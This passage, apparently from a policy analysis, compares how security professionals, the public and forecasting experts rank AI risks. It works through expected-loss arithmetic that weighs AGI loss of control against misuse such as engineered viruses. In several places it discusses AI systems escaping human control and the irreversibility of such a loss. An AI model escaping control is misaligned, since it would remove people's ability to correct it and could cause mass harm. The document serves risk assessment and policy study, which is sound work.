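Wording partly explains the contrast with the IST respondents, most of whom put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. "Moderate" and "significant" don't correspond to any particular probability. A retired general who sees a 1 percent chance of human extinction could reasonably call that a significant risk, because so much is at stake. The Politico question also had no time limit. But wording can't account for the 17 percent who chose "almost certain", which is hard to reconcile with a probability below 1 percent within 50 years, even if the question covers a much longer period.

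Psychometric research offers a plausible reason for the public's alarm. Most people have no say in how companies build AI, and they would bear much of the risk. Many national security professionals have some influence over how the government uses AI, which could reduce their dread even if they doubt that operators can control a runaway system. Neither the polls nor the IST survey measured whether respondents felt they had such influence.

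But the polls don't show that the public would rank the danger first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver Ortutay and Sanders interviewed said his main concern was losing his job. If pollsters had asked Americans to name only three threats, job loss might well have pushed extinction off the list, as misuse and disinformation may have done among professionals.

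The two groups clearly differ on foreign rivals. Slightly fewer than half of the adults in that poll considered competition with China highly important, which put it well below human control. The professionals ranked adversaries first. Competing with a country is not the same as defending against its use of AI, but the gap between the groups is what one would expect if people's jobs influence which dangers they put first.

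The professionals ranked the threats before the summer's security incidents became public, which complicates any comparison with the September polls. By then, the public had heard about those incidents, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. About half of the respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant what they said, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Some of the public's extra alarm may therefore reflect two months of bad news that the professionals had not heard.

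## Is it reasonable to expect AGI soon and rank its risks low?

Expecting AGI soon and ranking its risks low can be reasonable, but only if someone also believes, for example, that AGI would have less than about a 1-in-200 chance of causing a catastrophe once it exists, or that most AI catastrophes would come from people misusing AI. A low rank is harder to defend on the grounds that AGI is still some years away, because precautions also take years. The IST respondents don't seem complacent. Of the 56 who gave usable figures for both the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and the highest risk they thought society should accept, 45 percent put the actual risk above the acceptable level.

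### Expected loss

Expected loss offers one way to compare a likely but limited harm with an unlikely but enormous one. For AGI,

expected loss = P(AGI within the horizon) × conditional risk × size of the loss,

where the horizon is the period the forecaster cares about.

Suppose an official sees a 63 percent chance of AGI by 2032, a 2 percent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, and 10 million deaths if it did. She also sees a 30 percent chance that someone will use AI by 2032 in an attack that kills 100,000 people. All these figures are illustrative. (The 63 percent matches the share of IST respondents whose best guess was 2032 or earlier, but a share of people is not a probability.)

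| Threat | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, with a conditional risk of 2 percent | 0.63 × 0.02 = 1.26 percent | 10 million | 126,000 |
| Misuse attack | 30 percent | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| AGI, with a conditional risk of 0.4 percent | 0.63 × 0.004 ≈ 0.25 percent | 10 million | about 25,000 |

At a conditional risk of 2 percent, AGI has about four times the expected loss of the attack. The order reverses when the conditional risk falls below

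30,000 / (0.63 × 10,000,000) ≈ 0.0048,

or about 0.5 percent. Nobody has measured the conditional risk of AGI, so two careful officials could easily end up on opposite sides of that line.

The official in the example is no more alarmed than a typical IST respondent. Her 1.26 percent is at the low end of the range that most of them chose for an AI-caused catastrophe before 2050.

The result also depends on whose deaths she counts. IST asked about threats to US national security. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, so if an AGI catastrophe killed people evenly around the world, about 5,000 of the expected deaths would be American. If the misuse were an attack on an American city, all 30,000 of its expected deaths could be in the United States, and misuse would then rank first.

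Some people also reject averages as a guide to rare disasters. By the official's figures, there is almost a 99 percent chance that AGI causes no catastrophe in this way, while the attack has nearly a one-in-three chance of happening. If she wants to prevent the deaths she is most likely to see, she will give priority to preventing the attack. But the simple formula leaves out the possibility that 10 million deaths would be much more than 100 times as bad as 100,000 if hospitals, food supplies and governments stopped working.

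### If AGI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe

The most direct justification for ranking AGI's risks low is a low probability of disaster even if AGI arrives. An official might expect AGI to act only on instructions, or expect engineers to contain most failures before many people die.

This requires a lot of confidence, though. Suppose she thinks people would lose control of AGI about a third of the time, which is close to the IST respondents' median forecast for AI in general within ten years. To keep the conditional risk below 0.5 percent, the share of those failures that end in catastrophe would have to be less than

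0.005 / 0.33 ≈ 0.015,

or about one in 66. That may be true if most failures resemble the security incidents of summer 2026, but those incidents involved weaker systems than AGI.

Experts asked a similar question give higher figures. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period before 2050. That is ten times the 0.5 percent threshold, for a disaster with at least 80 times as many deaths.

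The 5 percent presumably includes disasters in which people use AI as a weapon. If only a tenth of it came from systems escaping control, the conditional risk from loss of control would be 0.5 percent, and at 800 million deaths the expected loss would still be far larger than that of the attack in the example. But most of the other nine-tenths would then come from misuse, which would rank higher still. The panel's forecasts are therefore a good reason to doubt that very capable AI would be safe, but they don't show that loss of control should rank above misuse.

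### If AGI is several years away

An official who plans only as far as the end of 2028 can leave out most of the risk from AGI. She also has to leave out most of the risk of misuse, so a short horizon does not always change the order. If the attack is equally likely in each of the six years from 2027 to 2032, its chance over the first two is

1 − 0.7^(1/3) ≈ 0.11,

which gives about 11,000 expected deaths. If she sees a 10 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028, her expected loss from AGI is 0.10 × 0.02 × 10 million = 20,000 deaths, so AGI still ranks first. For a colleague who puts the chance of AGI by then below 1 percent, the figure is under 2,000. A short horizon therefore supports a low rank only for someone who is fairly sure that AGI will not arrive early. (A long delay between AGI's arrival and any catastrophe would also lower the figure.)

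The main objection is that preparation takes time. If governments needed five years to build reliable safeguards and AGI arrived in 2032, they would have to start in 2027. An official who planned only as far as 2028 would see little reason to start then, and would be late by the time her plans extended to 2032. One IST respondent made a similar complaint about colleagues: "They think they have time to act, react, and plan."

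The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030 and a 25% chance that it would not happen by 2034. A restriction in 2030 would leave little time before 2032, and a later one might leave none.

Governments can move faster once a system is in use. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.

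An official could also wait for a warning and act then. The panel's experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. If such an event did happen, they thought it was as likely to come by 2035 as later. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of

0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31,

or a 31 percent chance of such an event by 2035. Most IST respondents expected AGI by then, so for them AGI could easily come before a disaster large enough to force governments to act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found that only 5 percent of respondents were very confident that reliable warning signs would precede AGI.

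A smaller shock might be enough. In August 2026, within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, members of a congressional subcommittee requested a briefing from the company, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. But these were requests for information and did not make the next model safer.

### If little can be done about AGI

A person can also rank threats by how much good an extra dollar or hour of work would do. Suppose the official's budget could prevent either a third of the expected deaths from misuse or 5 percent of those from AGI. She would save 10,000 expected lives by working on misuse and 6,300 by working on AGI. Misuse should come first unless her budget could reduce the risk from AGI by at least

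10,000 / 126,000 ≈ 0.08,

or 8 percent.

This is a good way to choose projects, but it is less suitable for answering IST's question, which was about threats rather than the best use of money. Someone who ranks by what their own office can change may also leave out a problem that another part of government could solve, and professional remits encourage this.

Most IST respondents rated model testing and technical safeguards as effective against catastrophic AI risks, so they would have trouble arguing that nothing can be done. Several also complained that the government had invested too little in testing AI and could not check companies' claims for itself. The government could build that capacity, which would help against both misuse and loss of control. A problem may also seem intractable because few people have worked on it.

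### If misuse comes first

Many respondents may have ranked misuse above AGI because they expected misuse to do serious harm sooner. A country hit by an engineered virus in 2028 would be less able to deal with AGI in 2032. Some precautions against misuse would also help with AGI. If a company stops hostile governments from stealing its current models, it will be better prepared to protect an AGI.

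Misuse could be the larger danger too. The example above included only one kind of misuse, an attack that kills 100,000 people. Suppose the official also sees a separate 2 percent chance that someone will use AI to make a virus that kills 10 million. This adds 200,000 expected deaths, bringing the total for misuse to 230,000, compared with 126,000 for AGI. Many IST respondents could have had beliefs like these. They estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe without dividing it between human attackers and runaway systems, so their forecasts are consistent with either danger being larger.

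The best argument against putting misuse first is that losing control of an AI system could be irreversible. After an attack with an engineered virus, investigators can find out how the attackers made it, and governments can tighten controls on the companies that sell DNA. But if people lost control of a system more capable than they are, they might never get the chance to correct their mistake. That danger may deserve attention first even if misuse arrives sooner, especially if preparing for it is slow. The harm would also extend beyond the people killed, because everyone born afterwards would have to live with the result.

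But misuse can also be irreversible. Nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world, and a dictator with advanced AI might be impossible to remove. Some losses of control, meanwhile, last only a few hours. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prioritize permanent harms from both misuse and loss of control. IST's list of threats did not separate these from temporary harms.

It is also uncertain whether misuse will cause the first major disaster. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered what might cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation by humans ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. People would presumably be behind many of the cyberattacks,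 but a faulty program running a power grid could cause a disaster without anyone intending harm.

### Whether respondents exceeded their own limits

The survey partly tested whether respondents' views were consistent. Fifty-six people estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe before 2050 and also gave the highest such risk they thought society should accept.

| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number |
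|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45 percent | 25 |
| In the same range | 16 percent | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39 percent | 22 |

IST wanted a "Compton constant" for AI, a measure of how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control of advanced AI against its benefits. The idea came from the physicist Arthur Compton. According to the report's foreword, in 1942 he had to estimate the chance that an atomic explosion would set fire to the air and kill everything on the planet, before choosing whether the work should continue. The catastrophe question is an imperfect measure of how policymakers make this trade-off for AI, because it also covers attacks by terrorists who use AI.

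Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the first two rows to count 61 percent of respondents as at or above their own limit. That figure may be slightly too high, because respondents chose ranges. Someone who thought the risk was 2 percent and would accept 4 percent would give the same range, 1 to under 5 percent, for both. The share at or above the limit is therefore between 45 and 61 percent.

Elsewhere in the report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state that most respondents believe the current risk exceeds their personal threshold, but their figures don't support this. Only 25 of the 56 (45 percent) were clearly above their threshold, which is 23 percent of the full sample, and the estimates covered the whole period to 2050.

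A respondent can consistently expect more risk than she would accept. If she would accept a 1 percent risk and expects 5 percent, she thinks society is taking too much risk. Her views would conflict only if she also wanted development to continue as it is. IST respondents generally preferred to lean towards caution, so most of those who expected more risk than they would accept probably did not want that.

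The comparison shows that many of these people thought the danger from AI was unacceptably high, which makes indifference a poor explanation for their ranking. It doesn't show where they should have ranked AGI, because it compares each person's estimate with the risk they would accept, not one threat with another. Suppose one respondent would accept a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe and expects 3 percent, nearly all of it from engineered viruses. Her estimate is far above her limit, and she should rank misuse first. Another would accept 20 percent and expects 10 percent, nearly all of it from runaway AI. His estimate is well below his limit, but he should rank loss of control first.

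### Do people who expect faster progress expect more harm?

When forecasters imagine faster progress, they usually expect more harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered a world of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. These are the median expert's estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years:

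| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

The relative difference is largest by 2030, when rapid progress makes a catastrophe more than twelve times as likely. AI accounts for about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century with rapid progress, and roughly 30 percent with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought dangers unrelated to AI were substantial.

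The panel expected smaller harms to grow as well. The median expert forecast that Americans would report $46 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Experts also gave about a one-in-four chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

The same experts answered for both scenarios, so the panel shows that they think faster progress adds to the danger. It does not show that experts who expect AGI early are more worried than their colleagues. Among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the link between early timelines and worry was weak.

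Suppose one person sees an 80 percent chance of the rapid world and a 20 percent chance of the slow one, and another sees the reverse. If both accept the panel's medians, the first should put the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 at

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 percent,

and the second at 1.8 percent. They disagree strongly about speed, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of only 2.3. The conditional risk can vary much more than that from one person to the next.

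A survey about jobs gives better evidence of how individuals connect progress with harm. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the public with staff at Anthropic, which also published the study. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees answered in August 2026. The study weighted the public sample by age, education, income and other characteristics, but everyone in it had volunteered for an online panel.

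Staff expected more of AI than US adults did. Ninety-one percent of staff thought it would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by then, while employed US adults expected 28 percent.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in both groups. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, most staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12 percent in 2030, while most US workers expected about 8 percent or less.

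The correlation does not prove that expecting better AI makes people expect unemployment, since respondents may also have generalised from their own jobs to everyone else's. It also does not show that their forecasts are right. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who co-wrote the study, saw no relative rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to automation by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

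*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Claude users who reported the largest gains in speed were more worried about losing jobs to AI. But in a June survey, Anthropic (2026) found that people who used Claude in the most automated way expected it to take over more of their tasks within a year and were also the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. Someone can expect AI to cause widespread unemployment and still think they will do well themselves.

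Faster progress also brings larger expected benefits. In the economic model in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, knowledge workers' job prospects worsen when the economy grows faster than it ever has, but society also becomes far wealthier. A person who expects rapid progress could therefore expect more harm than a sceptic and still be more enthusiastic about AI.

The jobs survey is a useful comparison, although unemployment is a much milder harm than a catastrophe. Anthropic's staff and the public disagreed about what AI would be able to do, but made a similar connection between automation and unemployment. Security practitioners and AI safety leaders have almost the opposite disagreement, since they nearly agree on when AGI will arrive but disagree about how dangerous it will be. Convincing the practitioners that AGI will arrive in 2030 instead of 2032 would probably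 do little to change their ranking, but evidence about how often failures of control become catastrophes could change it much more.
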